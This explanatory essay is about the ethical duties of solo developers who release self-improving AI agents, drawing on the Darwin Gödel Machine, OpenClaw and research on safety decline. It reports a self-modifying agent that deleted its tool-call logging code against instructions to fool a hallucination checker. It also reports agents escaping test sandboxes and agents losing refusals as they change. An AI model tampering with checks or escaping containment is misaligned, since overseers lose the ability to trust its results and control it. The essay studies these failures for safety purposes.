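# Ethical obligations of independent developers of powerful AI systems, and whether to consult outside bodies before release

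## What decision does a developer working alone face before release?

An independent AI developer is a person or small informal group building AI systems outside any company, university or government body that would review the work. Most of what they build is harmless. The worry is about agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or an email account. The greatest worry is self-improving agents, which change their own instructions, memory, code or trained parameters and keep the changes that score better. One programmer can now build such a system around a language model that somebody else trained, and publish it in a day without an employer's approval. The ethical question is what that programmer owes to everyone else, and whether that includes consulting somebody outside before release.

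People were asking this question before the tools existed. In November 2020, a user called MrLight posted "Should I do it?" on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long argued about the dangers of AI. He described, as a hypothetical, a small program that would improve itself without further help until it became an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to deal with any number of different problems. He had written and tested the components one by one. He still had to rewrite them in a faster language, join them up and press Start, and he could not be sure that anyone could stop the process afterwards. He had left a mathematics degree unfinished and had been programming for 34 years.

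He saw four options. He could write the program and see what happened. He could publish the method without the program, as "a gift to humanity". He could look for a funder to pay for a secure environment, but the funder would then have some control over the result. Or he could do nothing and watch someone else have the idea. In his hypothetical, he had already turned to his own government, other governments and "the economy" (he probably meant industry), and nobody had answered. His replies to commenters suggested that the situation was real. He wrote that he was only a few months from completion and was talking to universities and specialists, none of whom could answer the moral question for him.

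The developer had to decide whether to publish his idea. He reasoned that if he was mistaken, he should publish, because some reader would find the flaw and he could move on to other work. If he was right and nobody believed him, he should not publish, because a programmer who thought the risk trivial would implement the idea out of curiosity. The right choice therefore depended on whether he was right, which he did not know and would have to publish to find out.

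Commenters were unimpressed with MrLight's post, and its score stood at minus three. They told him that the design most likely would not work, and that if it did, he would lose control of it and human life would end a bit later. They also said that nobody who claims to know all the possible problems should be trusted with anything safety-critical. If he must run the program, they advised, he should use a computer with no network connection and commit himself to a precaution: if the program improved itself in any way, he would show it to someone well versed in AI safety before reconnecting. They wanted him to talk to AI safety researchers in particular, not just AI researchers at a university. MrLight answered that no isolated machine had the computing capacity he needed.

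The program would almost certainly have failed. About five years later, his forum profile showed no other post. But he understood the basic problem when hardly anyone in his position could have built anything dangerous.

### Four decisions

He pictured himself at home in front of a flashing red button, wondering whether to press it. His account combines four decisions, and he switches between them from one sentence to the next.

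A developer working alone must first decide whether to build the system at all. By the time the developer posted, he had mostly settled this by building it component by component, as most developers probably do. Others have considered the question more deliberately. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who once set out to build an AGI himself and later became one of the best-known writers on its dangers, recalls in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) realising that for six years he had not let what he learned change his plans, and that he had to stop. He writes that "I'm not ready" was terribly hard to say in a field where both the public and fellow researchers are interested in code. The game programmer John Carmack chose to work on AGI, in a 2019 announcement reproduced on the software developer Simon Willison's weblog (Willison, 2019), because he thought it was possible, enormously valuable, and something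 he could influence to some degree. He called this "a Pascal's Mugging sort of logic", after a thought experiment in which a tiny chance of a vast payoff outweighs every other consideration. At that point, neither man's decision had released anything to other people.

Running the program is a separate decision, and the one that frightened MrLight most. A finished program does nothing until it runs, and then it matters which machine it runs on, what that machine connects to and who can stop it. He expected little trouble at the start ("Little baby steps") and asked how he would recognise when things began to go bad. He doubted that he could still shut the program down by then, because companies and governments would have an interest in it and there would be contracts and laws. He also saw that somebody could steal the algorithm from a networked computer and turn it into a virus, so running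 the program could lead to a release that nobody had chosen.

The advice about the isolated computer came down to limited disclosure, which meant showing the work to one person who understands the danger. Going to a funder is also disclosure, though a funder has a stake in the answer. A few competent readers could have checked the method for the flaw the developer half hoped it had, and the number of people able to misuse it would have stayed small if those readers kept it to themselves. This case for telling a few people is easily mistaken for a case for publishing. *Let's reimplement Eurisko*, an older LessWrong thread, discusses rebuilding a program from around 1980 that revised its own rules. One commenter there argued that secrecy is no protection and that "the good guys" should be as well informed as the bad ones, but allowed that this might be too trite. Even if the argument is correct,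 a developer can inform the good guys without informing everybody.

Release to all means making a system, its code or a working description of it available to people the developer does not control. The "gift to humanity" fits this definition although it contains no program, because by his own account a curious reader could have written one from it. Since a description is enough, the four decisions need not come in order, and he could have released something he had never run.

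### Agents, scaffolds and weights

The 2020 program was speculative, but the systems that raise the question now have standard parts. What a developer can check or take back depends on the part.

The most familiar agent is OpenClaw, which a single developer, Peter Steinberger, built as a "weekend project" and released in November 2025 (Binns, 2026). People install it on their own computers and give it orders through WhatsApp or Discord. According to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, a user sends it a goal and it breaks the goal into steps, finds and installs the tools it needs, works on any problems it meets, and returns to the user only for passwords or payment details. A friend of the article's writer planned to give an agent called Samantha a preloaded credit card with a $100 limit, as an experiment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an agent as a system that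 works in a loop, in which the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the outcome, and the model adapts its plan. A chatbot that answers once and waits does not meet this definition. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that agents differ from earlier generative AI in that they act, directly affecting the systems they connect to.

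This makes the decision to run an agent weightier than the decision to run ordinary software. An agent with an email account is already dealing with other people before its release, while a new word processor on its author's laptop affects nobody else. Steinberger accepts much of this. In a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *State of the Claw*, he said that the capabilities that make an agent valuable can also allow leaks and unwanted actions, and that users need to understand what authority their agents have. He recommends that a personal agent accept instructions only from its owner, and that anyone who puts an agent in a group chat confine it to a closed environment.

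The scaffold is the code around the model. If someone asks an agent to book a dentist's appointment, the language model can only write the email. The scaffold sends it, waits for the reply, passes the reply to the model and stores the date. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses "scaffold" only for the tools and services, and "harness" for the part that runs the loop. *SIA* (2026), a paper on a self-improving system, uses both words for everything in the agent that is fixed code rather than model output. The broader sense suits a developer working alone, who often writes all of this code. A developer who could never afford to train a model can still change what a model is able to do by writing its scaffold. In *AgentSynth* (2025), a test of agents that operate a computer, a scaffold with explicit planning and self-checking roughly doubled the success of two weaker models on the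 easiest level.

A self-improving agent changes some of these parts by itself. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) distinguishes such agents from static ones by the internal states they can modify from their own experience, which it lists as the model, the instructions and memory, the tools, and the overall architecture. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) groups much the same material into three categories. Three levels are enough for judging a release, and the dentist example can illustrate all of them.

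- Instructions and memory. After a failed attempt the agent leaves itself a note that this surgery answers only the telephone. The experiments in *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026) worked this way: the model had instructions to check a folder of notes before responding, to write down feedback in general form, and to update old notes instead of piling up duplicates.
- Code. The agent writes a small program that places telephone calls and adds it to its own scaffold.
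- Weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model responds. Here the agent no longer looks up the rule about the surgery, because further training has made telephoning its habit. The system in *SIA* updates both its scaffold and its weights.

Anyone can read an agent's notes, and a patient programmer can read its code, but nobody can tell what the agent will do by reading billions of altered weights. The deeper the change, the more the developer has to rely on testing.

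An agent can change a model's weights only if it has them. *SIA* uses OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify. A company that rents out access to a closed model can shut a developer's account, but no company can cut off a developer who has already downloaded open weights. Bengio and colleagues report estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability.

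An outside body is any organisation beyond the developer that could advise on a release or assess it. In medicine, for example, a doctor who wants to try a new drug on patients first takes the plan to an ethics committee. AI has safety institutes, private evaluators and regulators, but it is unclear which of them would respond to a developer they don't know.

### What a lone developer lacks

In a large company, a finished system passes through several people before release, and some of them have the job of finding reasons to wait. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, a document on how the company plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. Most such efforts are voluntary, and a framework doesn't prove good judgement, but it does give staff a standard to check decisions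 against. Established researchers have other channels. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Jeff Clune mentions co-authoring papers on the dangers and advising American, European and Canadian officials at their invitation. The developer in MrLight's hypothetical gets no reply from governments.

Working alone, he had no employer's review, so nobody could hold up the project by refusing to approve it. He had no security team, although he saw that a thief could turn his algorithm into a weapon. He had no legal advice, and he expected contracts and laws to come up only after the program was running. He also had no colleagues who could object. Strangers on a forum raised some good objections, but they did not know the design, and he could close the page whenever he liked.

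A successful project can acquire some of this later. Steinberger hired a security researcher who, according to flyingpenguin's hostile blog post *OpenClaw Creator Makes Strong Case Against OpenClaw*, was the only person ever to have sent in a fix with a vulnerability report. By then, other people already had the software. However, a developer working alone is also free of some things that distort judgement in companies, such as launch dates and sales targets.

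### Why release is hard to undo

OpenClaw's first recorded code dates from 25 November 2025. Less than three months later, Willison (2026) noted 10,000 recorded changes from 600 contributors and 196,000 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. (A star is a bookmark, so the figure measures interest, not installations.) By then the founder of AI.com was advertising an easy-to-use version, which Willison suspected did not yet exist. United Nations University's *the lobster in the machine* reports 247,000 stars and describes Steinberger as having shipped the project "essentially solo" with the help of AI agents. Attention on this scale is extremely rare, and most code that individuals publish attracts none, but a developer cannot know beforehand how much a release will attract.

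Each person who downloads a program has a complete copy. If the author deletes the original, those copies remain, along with any derivatives others have published under new names, and a correction reaches only those who install it. Flyingpenguin quotes Steinberger as saying "the cat's out of the bag" when the subject of non-technical users running OpenClaw without understanding the risks came up. The source is unfriendly and the quotation is second-hand, but it describes published code accurately. Bengio and colleagues write in the Singapore consensus that the risks of model weights spread "internationally and irreversibly" after release, and that users can remove the safeguards relatively easily. A published method is even harder to withdraw, because readers remember it.

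Some releases are easier to reverse than others. If an agent works only through a company's hosted model, that company can still cut it off, and a developer can end a service that runs on their own server by shutting the server down. Self-improvement makes a release harder to reverse, because copies on other people's machines keep changing, each in its own way, and eventually none of them may match the program the developer tested. Waiting a month delays the release but leaves the developer free to choose either option later, which releasing now does not.

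There are two views on whether an independent developer should consult an outside body before releasing a powerful AI system. One is that they always should, whatever they then decide. The other is that they do not have to, or, in a stronger version, that they should not.

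## How capable can a self-improving agent built by one person be?

One person can now build an agent that rewrites its own code and becomes measurably better at programming. MrLight feared a program that keeps improving until nobody can stop it, but no published agent of this kind has come close to that. The best-documented one shows fairly clearly how much the method can achieve and what limits it.

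### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own scaffold. The five researchers work at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI. Clune, one of the two senior authors, also co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company devoted to self-improving AI. Although the project had five researchers, they trained no model and used existing ones through their providers' ordinary paid interfaces, so one programmer with enough money could repeat the work.

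The run begins with a single agent, made up of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a scaffold with two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other views files or overwrites them whole. The system then produces one new agent in each of 80 rounds, while the model's weights stay fixed throughout.

A round starts with the choice of a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Each agent's chance of selection is proportional to a weight:

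$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

Here α is the share of test tasks the agent solves and n is the number of working "children" it already has. The first factor favours agents that solve more tasks, and the second favours those with fewer working children. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. With four children its weight falls to 0.1, which is still about twice the weight of an agent that solves a fifth of its tasks and has no children.

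Next, a second model (OpenAI's o1) reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, worded as a request to a software engineer. The parent carries out the request on its own code to produce the child. One early child, from which many later agents descended, gained a command that replaces a single exact piece of text in a file and reports an error if that text occurs twice.

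The child then attempts ten tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problem reports from open-source Python projects, in which hidden tests check each repair. Children that can still edit code attempt 50 more tasks, and the strongest attempt another 140.

Finally, the system adds the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Zhang and colleagues keep these lower-scoring children because a change that lowers the score may be needed for a later improvement. The ancestry of their best agent includes two drops in score.

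After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. In one reduced version of the system, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements never fed back into the improver, and progress soon levelled off. In another, the system kept only the latest agent, and one bad change hampered everything after it. Self-modification therefore accounted for some of the gain. The final agent was about level with the best open-source agent that the SWE-bench team had verified, and behind the best closed ones.

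The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. Testing one on 60 Polyglot tasks with a cheaper model cost about $5, so a developer who can't afford the SWE-bench run could do a smaller experiment, testing 80 agents on Polyglot for about $400 plus the cost of writing the changes.

The gains also transfer to other models. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of the tasks in the original scaffold and 59.5% in the evolved one. Anyone who downloads a released scaffold can run it with a newer model, so the agent may become more capable than the developer measured at release.

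The machine could not change the model or the rules for choosing parents and keeping children. A successor, *Hyperagents* (2026), makes the part that generates improvements editable as well.

### Proof, measurement and cheating

The name refers to *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), which describes a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after finding a mathematical proof that the rewrite helps. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what is known of its environment, and its utility function, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. It then searches for a proof that switching to some new code now gives higher utility than keeping the current code. Keeping the current code includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so a proof means that waiting would gain nothing. Schmidhuber calls such a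 change globally optimal.

Proof is a very demanding standard. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, and Schmidhuber accepts that his machine must ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove. A worse difficulty is practical: nobody can write axioms for proving that a coding agent will do better with a new search tool, because that depends on how a language model responds. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced proof with a test score, which made the machine possible to build but also made it possible for the machine to raise its score by cheating.

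The researchers found the cheating in a side experiment. With very long inputs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its results, such as a list of passed tests, without running anything. The researchers set the system to fix this. Their scaffold logged markers whenever a tool really ran, and a checking program looked for those markers in the model's own text, where they would show that the model was imitating a tool. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by honest means, such as deleting tool results that it could not match to a real call. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the code that logs the markers, against explicit instructions, so the checker had nothing to find. The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating happened more often when they did not.

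Requiring proof probably would not have prevented the removal of the markers. Removing them was a real improvement under the scoring rule as written, so a proof searcher using that rule could have approved the change. A proof guarantees progress only towards the stated goal, which for a developer working alone is usually a number produced by a script he wrote himself.

### What a hobbyist can run in 2026

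In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published autoresearch, which lets anyone with one good graphics card run automated experiments (his announcement is reproduced on the website Garry's List). A person writes instructions in a text file, and an agent edits a training program of about 630 lines. After each edit, the program trains a small language model for exactly five minutes. The agent keeps the edit if the model predicts unseen text better than before, and then tries another. In *I Let Karpathy's AutoResearch Agent Run Overnight!*, Nekkalapu (2026) reports more than 40 experiments in one night and some surprisingly creative changes to the model's design. He also says the project gained 60,000 stars on GitHub within a week.

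Autoresearch is not quite a self-improving agent, because the model that edits the program is not the model that improves. The first is a capable model that somebody else trained, and the second is far too small to ever take over the editing. For a sense of scale, *Karpathy's Autoresearch* (Bansal, 2026) reports that Karpathy's related nanochat project trains a model of the class of GPT-2, a 2019 design, in about two hours on eight data-centre chips. Karpathy wants many agents to work in parallel like a research community, and he thinks they can improve any measure that is reasonably easy to evaluate (Fortune, 2026). That condition excludes a great deal, including safety, since an agent can quickly try a hundred ways to lower a prediction error but cannot easily measure whether strangers will be safe around it.

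A single developer can also obtain systems that do change themselves. Zhang and colleagues published the code for the Darwin Gödel Machine, so nobody has to rebuild it from the paper. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two later designs. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the performance of whole lineages of agents instead of single agents. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a task, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine needs many generations beforehand.

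The model inside the scaffold matters at least as much, and the hobbyist is not far behind on models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The gap in cyber capabilities is larger, at 6 to 7 months, according to an October 2026 entry on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. All these figures come from standard tests with simple scaffolds. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, objects that such tests give an incomplete picture because they leave out the scaffolds that developers use and that companies train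 their models in.

The "four months behind" figure also describes the best open model, which is rarely small enough to run on a home computer. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, while a good home graphics card has a few dozen gigabytes. A hobbyist can rent machines that hold it or use a smaller model.

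### Can the loop sustain itself?

One person still can't train a frontier model, because that takes a data centre. Zhang and colleagues left even the retraining of an existing model to future work because of the computation involved. This limit matters because the frightening version of self-improvement needs the whole loop, in which better AI produces research that leads to still better AI.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out what the loop would need. They ask when progress would go on accelerating without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. In their basic model the answer depends on three quantities, which can be labelled a, b and c. Suppose AI algorithms become 1% more efficient. This changes the pace of further discoveries directly by a per cent; the effect includes the tendency of ideas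 to become harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones. It also makes AI models c per cent more capable, and each 1% of added capability speeds up discovery by b per cent. Progress accelerates by itself if

$$a + bc > 1$$

With invented values of 0.6 for a, 0.3 for b and 0.8 for c, the sum is 0.84, and growth slows down even though AI is helping with its own development. If b doubles to 0.6, the sum becomes 1.08 and growth speeds up. So an AI system can contribute a great deal to its own improvement without causing an explosion.

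Cunningham and colleagues restate the condition in points on Epoch's index, and calculate that each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from AI engineers' reports about their own work that the actual gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. They call this calculation rough and find that the figure has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

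Their estimate concerns the whole enterprise of AI research, with its data centres and thousands of staff. One developer has a much weaker self-improvement loop, because the agent can improve the code around the model but cannot turn those improvements into a stronger frontier model. Zhang and colleagues say that their system is limited by its underlying model, and they leave open whether longer runs would keep producing gains. For now, a hobbyist's agent is more likely to improve substantially because a company has published new weights than because of its own work.

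### Safety that declines as agents change

An agent can become more dangerous without becoming much more capable. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) uses the word "misevolution" for self-modification that goes wrong in unintended ways. Designers usually choose an agent's self-update rule to maximise success at tasks. That goal does not reward the agent for remaining cautious, so it can lose its caution without any drop in its score.

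One experiment used a coding agent that summarises lessons from its past work without changing the model's weights. After three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, the researchers gave it requests for harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of them without the accumulated lessons and 54.4% with them, and the share it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

In another experiment, a simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then deteriorated abruptly by round 60. The logs recorded an unreasonable refund in between, for which the agent received a high rating. After that, it treated refunds as the way to get good ratings. A developer who stopped testing at round 50 would have seen nothing wrong.

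Agents that make or collect their own tools can also end up using unsafe ones. In one test, an agent writes a seemingly harmless tool for unpacking archive files, then uses it on an archive built to overwrite a system file. Agents behaved unsafely in an average of 65.5% of cases across eight language models and 25 pairs of tasks like this. When the researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular GitHub projects and let agents turn these into tools, even the model that refused most often did so only 7.28% of the time.

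Even a change that looks sensible can make a system less safe. Shao and colleagues let a system optimise its own workflow for programming, and it began making three attempts and choosing the best. The share of harmful requests it refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the choosing step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which was often the most harmful. The Darwin Gödel Machine also began making multiple attempts and using a model to choose between them, which Zhang and colleagues count as an improvement. They found no evidence of harmful behaviour in their agents, but they were measuring programming, and *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that evidence of capability is not evidence of safety.

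*SEABench* (2026) objects to Shao and colleagues' evidence for misevolution because they compared agents before and after self-modification without tracing particular failures to particular changes, so chance or some other factor might explain part of the difference. This is a fair criticism, and the models in the study are now old. Still, *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern with repeated measurements. Its agents stored experience only from harmless tasks, and a safety test every 20 steps showed a sharp early decline. No model returned to its starting level, and safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps. An agent built at home would probably also become less safe, though not by the same percentages.

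The repairs that Shao and colleagues tried only partly worked. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%, well short of the original 99.4%. Telling it to check outside code for danger worked better, raising refusals of malicious projects from 7.28% to 69.0%, but the agent still failed to refuse almost a third. A developer should add both instructions, since they take only a few lines of text, and should repeat the safety tests after the agent has been changing for a while.

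### Testing on an isolated computer

The commenters' advice to consult an expert after any self-improvement is no longer practical. An agent that leaves itself one useful note has improved itself in some way, and experts would not have time to advise every developer of such an agent.

The advice to use an isolated computer also needs qualifying. Well-resourced laboratories reported that, in 2026, agents they were testing got out of test environments and into other organisations' computers, and that in some cases staff had set up the test wrongly. These laboratories employ security specialists, so one person running an agent in a software sandbox on an everyday laptop should not expect to contain it better, although that agent will usually be worse at hacking than theirs.

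Physically disconnecting a machine is a stronger measure than a sandbox, and the laboratories' failures are not evidence against it, but it limits what the developer can test. A disconnected machine cannot reach a company's hosted model, and the best open models do not fit on it, so the agent under test is weaker than the one users will run. The test also leaves out real email accounts and web pages written by strangers, which would be the source of much of the trouble. Isolation is therefore a good precaution when a developer first runs a program, but good behavior in isolation is rather weak evidence that the program is safe to release.

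Most developers will eventually connect the agent to other systems, but they can still give it a separate machine, accounts with nothing of value in them, a spending limit and a time limit. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in sandboxes with strict time limits and restricted network access, and recorded every change so that they could trace and undo it. Developers can also keep the tests and logs where the agent cannot edit them, a precaution suggested by the case of the agent that deleted its markers.

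### Mistaken breakthroughs

Some developers will conclude that they have found something the laboratories missed. The LessWrong user eggsyntax (2025), in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, wrote that a growing number of people mistakenly believed they had made an important discovery with a chatbot's help. Typically, a chatbot has confirmed the discovery over a long conversation, the person has published nothing in the field, and the people they write to do not answer. Words such as "recursive" and "evolutionary" are also common, but they are weak evidence of a false discovery in this field because honest work on self-improving agents, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, uses them too.

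Eggsyntax recommends describing the work to a different chatbot, one with no memory of the earlier conversations, without saying whose work it is, and deciding beforehand how much weight to give the answer. The next step is to publicly register a specific prediction that could turn out false before running the experiment. A commenter, Charlie Steiner, objected that a lot of good science has no hypothesis or experiment, and that it is better to ask whether people know the state of their field and have made their idea useful to others. Eggsyntax mostly agreed, but worried that anybody who had been fooled would assume their own work was one of these exceptions.

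With self-improving agents there is less room for this dispute, because a test can refute the claim "my agent improves itself." The experiments of Zhang and colleagues show how to test it. They compared their system with one in which the improver stays fixed. They also took the best agent evolved on SWE-bench and tried it on Polyglot, a benchmark that had not been used to evolve it, where it solved 28.9% of the tasks against 14.2% for the original agent. Finally, they retested the best agent from a separate run on Polyglot. Its score fell from 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Luck alone will typically move a score on 50 tasks by about seven percentage points, and the best of many attempts is likely to be one of the lucky ones, so a hobbyist who looks only at the best result will nearly always see apparent progress.

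A calculation can show how much a promising result should change the developer's mind. The numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose that of every 100,000 people who believe they have built a program that will improve itself all the way to AGI, one is right. Suppose also that this developer has evidence 100 times likelier to turn up if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the evidence by that ratio:

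$$\frac{1}{99{,}999}\times 100 \approx \frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

After impressive evidence, the claim still has only about 1 chance in 1,000 of being true. A second piece of evidence, equally strong and independent of the first, would raise that to about 1 in 11. Most of what convinces people is weaker than this. A chatbot's praise and the developer's own excitement are about as likely for a false discovery as for a true one, so neither should change the estimate.

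Even a 1 in 1,000 chance that the claim is true is too high to ignore if it would mean the end of human control over AI. That chance justifies a quick check by somebody competent before the program runs, but not years of dread. Odds this low also explain why governments leave such letters unanswered.

An agent can do ordinary kinds of harm even if it runs on a mediocre model and does not improve itself. With access to someone's email account and credit card, it can leak a password, delete the wrong folder, install a stranger's malicious code or spend money that nobody meant to spend. Released hobby agents have already caused trouble of this kind. A developer who has correctly decided that his agent will not take over the world still has to test how it handles untrusted files, such as an archive sent by a stranger.

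## What does a developer owe to people affected by released code?

Unlike the person who installs an agent, the people who receive its emails, or whose messages are in the inbox it reads, did not choose to run it. Most of them will never hear of the program or its developer. Philosophers and computer ethicists have proposed several reasons for thinking that the developer owes these people something. Whether the obligation is weaker when the work is amateur, unpaid and well meant depends partly on which reason one accepts.

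### Risk without consent

Hansson's (2003) *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* starts from the claim that everyone has a prima facie moral right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that holds unless something outweighs it. If he is correct, a developer whose agent exposes strangers to risk without their agreement needs a justification that takes their interests into account. Showing that total gains exceed total losses is not enough, because the users could get all the gains while other people bear all the losses.

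The usual objection to a right against having risks imposed on you is that nobody could respect it, since almost everything people do puts somebody else at some risk. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, notes that most people think it is wrong to drive with a 1 in 10 chance of running over a pedestrian and acceptable with a chance of 1 in a billion, but that standard moral theories do not make clear where the line falls. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two replies. One is that a risk violates the right only above some threshold. The other is that the right is not absolute, and anyone who infringes it owes compensation. The paper finds serious practical problems with both and concludes that the objection seems fatal unless there is an adequate account of the threshold.

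This is a problem for the theory, but it matters little to the developer, who can see without an exact threshold that a 1 in 10 risk is above it. In practice, the developer usually doesn't know the probability, or knows it for one copy and forgets about the others. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance each day of sending a message that seriously harms somebody. A single copy would send its first such message after about 270 years, on average. If 10,000 people install the agent, the copies will together send an average of 36 or 37 a year. Each stranger still faces a tiny risk, so the release might be allowed under a threshold for the risk to any one person, but probably not under a threshold for the total harm.

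Amateur developers owe the people affected by their code the same as professionals do. If an AI agent leaks a medical letter, the damage is the same whoever wrote the agent, and the developer's being unpaid and well-meaning doesn't mean the person the letter concerns consented to the leak. A small audience and safeguards both lower the risk.

### Care in proportion to the harm

*On the Responsibility for Uses of Downstream Software* (Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky, 2019) adopts the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of responsibility, which is broader than the strict view that people are responsible only for harms they both caused and intended. Under her account, it is enough that someone's action was one significant cause among several and that they were careless, reckless or negligent. A developer therefore owes precautions, and owes more of them the worse and more likely the foreseeable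 harm is. The effort a precaution takes also matters. For example, it would be hard to excuse leaving out a one-line instruction to check outside code for danger.

One objection is that the outcome of a release depends so much on luck. Two developers may be equally careless in publishing their agents, yet nobody downloads one agent while the other empties a pensioner's bank account. Wolf and colleagues discuss this problem through the work of David Horner, who argues that tracing simple chains of causes will not settle who is responsible. They answer that luck is a factor but never excuses a failure to study the possible consequences. That seems right for a duty of care, because developers owe it before anyone knows how things will turn out. Both developers in the example failed in that duty.

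A developer can be negligent without meaning any harm, so good intentions are no defence. Being an amateur is a better excuse, but a limited one. It would be unfair to blame a hobbyist for missing a subtle flaw that a security specialist would have foreseen, but she knows that she lacks a specialist's training. Someone who has taught himself some electrical work may rewire his own lamp, but if he offers to rewire the neighbours' houses, his lack of training makes the offer worse. Being unpaid limits how many hours other people can demand of the hobbyist, but it doesn't entitle her to release untested code, since not releasing it takes no time.

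Wolf and colleagues also cite Michael Davis, who thinks it is rational for engineers to accept responsibility because doing so builds society's trust in them. That reason is weaker for an anonymous hobbyist, who has no profession to protect, but the strangers' claim to reasonable care does not depend on it.

### Making other people's wrongdoing easier

A thoroughly tested agent can still give a fraudster the tool he needs. In such cases, the developer's obligation comes from complicity. A person who knowingly makes a wrong easier to commit shares some responsibility for it, even though someone else chose to commit it. LeadDev, a publication for software engineers, describes complicity as being implicated in an abuse that somebody else commits, and urges technologists to consider what leverage they have over how people use technology.

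Developers can be complicit to different degrees in harm done with their code. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2023), in *When AI Moves Downstream*, imagine a program whose explicit purpose is to take control of a heart pacemaker without authorisation, and which someone else builds into a tool for assassination. They hold the program's developer directly culpable for the deaths. But the developer of an open-source machine-learning library that somebody later misuses may bear only what the philosopher Trystan Goetze calls vicarious responsibility. On this view, the developer has reason to feel shame and to answer for what happened, as a parent might for a child, without being to blame for it. Most AI agents fall somewhere between the library and the pacemaker program.

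One objection to holding developers responsible for misuse of their code is that the person who misuses it chose freely, so the wrong is theirs alone. Open-source developers have thought about this a good deal because they give up so much control over their work by letting anyone read, copy and change it.

### The deepfake project

Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, interviewed eleven people involved in an open-source tool for making deepfakes, videos in which software puts one person's face on another's body. They chose the project because, unusually, it had taken a public stand on ethics, and because the potential harm was clear. Henry Ajder and others had counted deepfakes online in 2019 and found that 96% were non-consensual pornography.

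The tool was derived from an algorithm that an anonymous user had posted on Reddit. It had a GitHub page, a message board and a chat server, with more than 500 users often online at once. No company was involved, but the project accepted donations. The interviewees wrote or tested code, helped users, moderated discussions or made deepfakes, some professionally. All were men, mostly from the United States and Europe, with a median of seven years' programming experience and two years with the project. Most interviews lasted about an hour, and two took place by text chat.

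Their main defence was "Freedom 0", the free software movement's principle that anyone may run a program for any purpose. The project's licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL), guarantees this freedom and requires published derivatives to carry the same terms. One leader said the licence left them unable to stop people using the software, though Widder and colleagues note that he had helped choose it. By the time of the interviews, the licence was practically impossible to change because many anonymous contributors would have had to consent.

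Freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose, has a serious argument behind it. Widder's Stack Overflow article *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?* explains that the Free Software Foundation opposes even a licence term that forbids torture, partly because nobody could enforce it. If every author added their own prohibitions, one against war and another against meat production, users could hardly comply with them all and would turn to commercial software. The rival Ethical Source movement writes such terms into licences anyway. Coraline Ada Ehmke, one of its leaders, suggests that corporate misuse is the more pressing concern, and that companies' lawyers care very much about what a licence says. Widder proposes thinking in probabilities, as security specialists do, and argues that a licence that deters some harmful users is worth something even if others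 ignore it.

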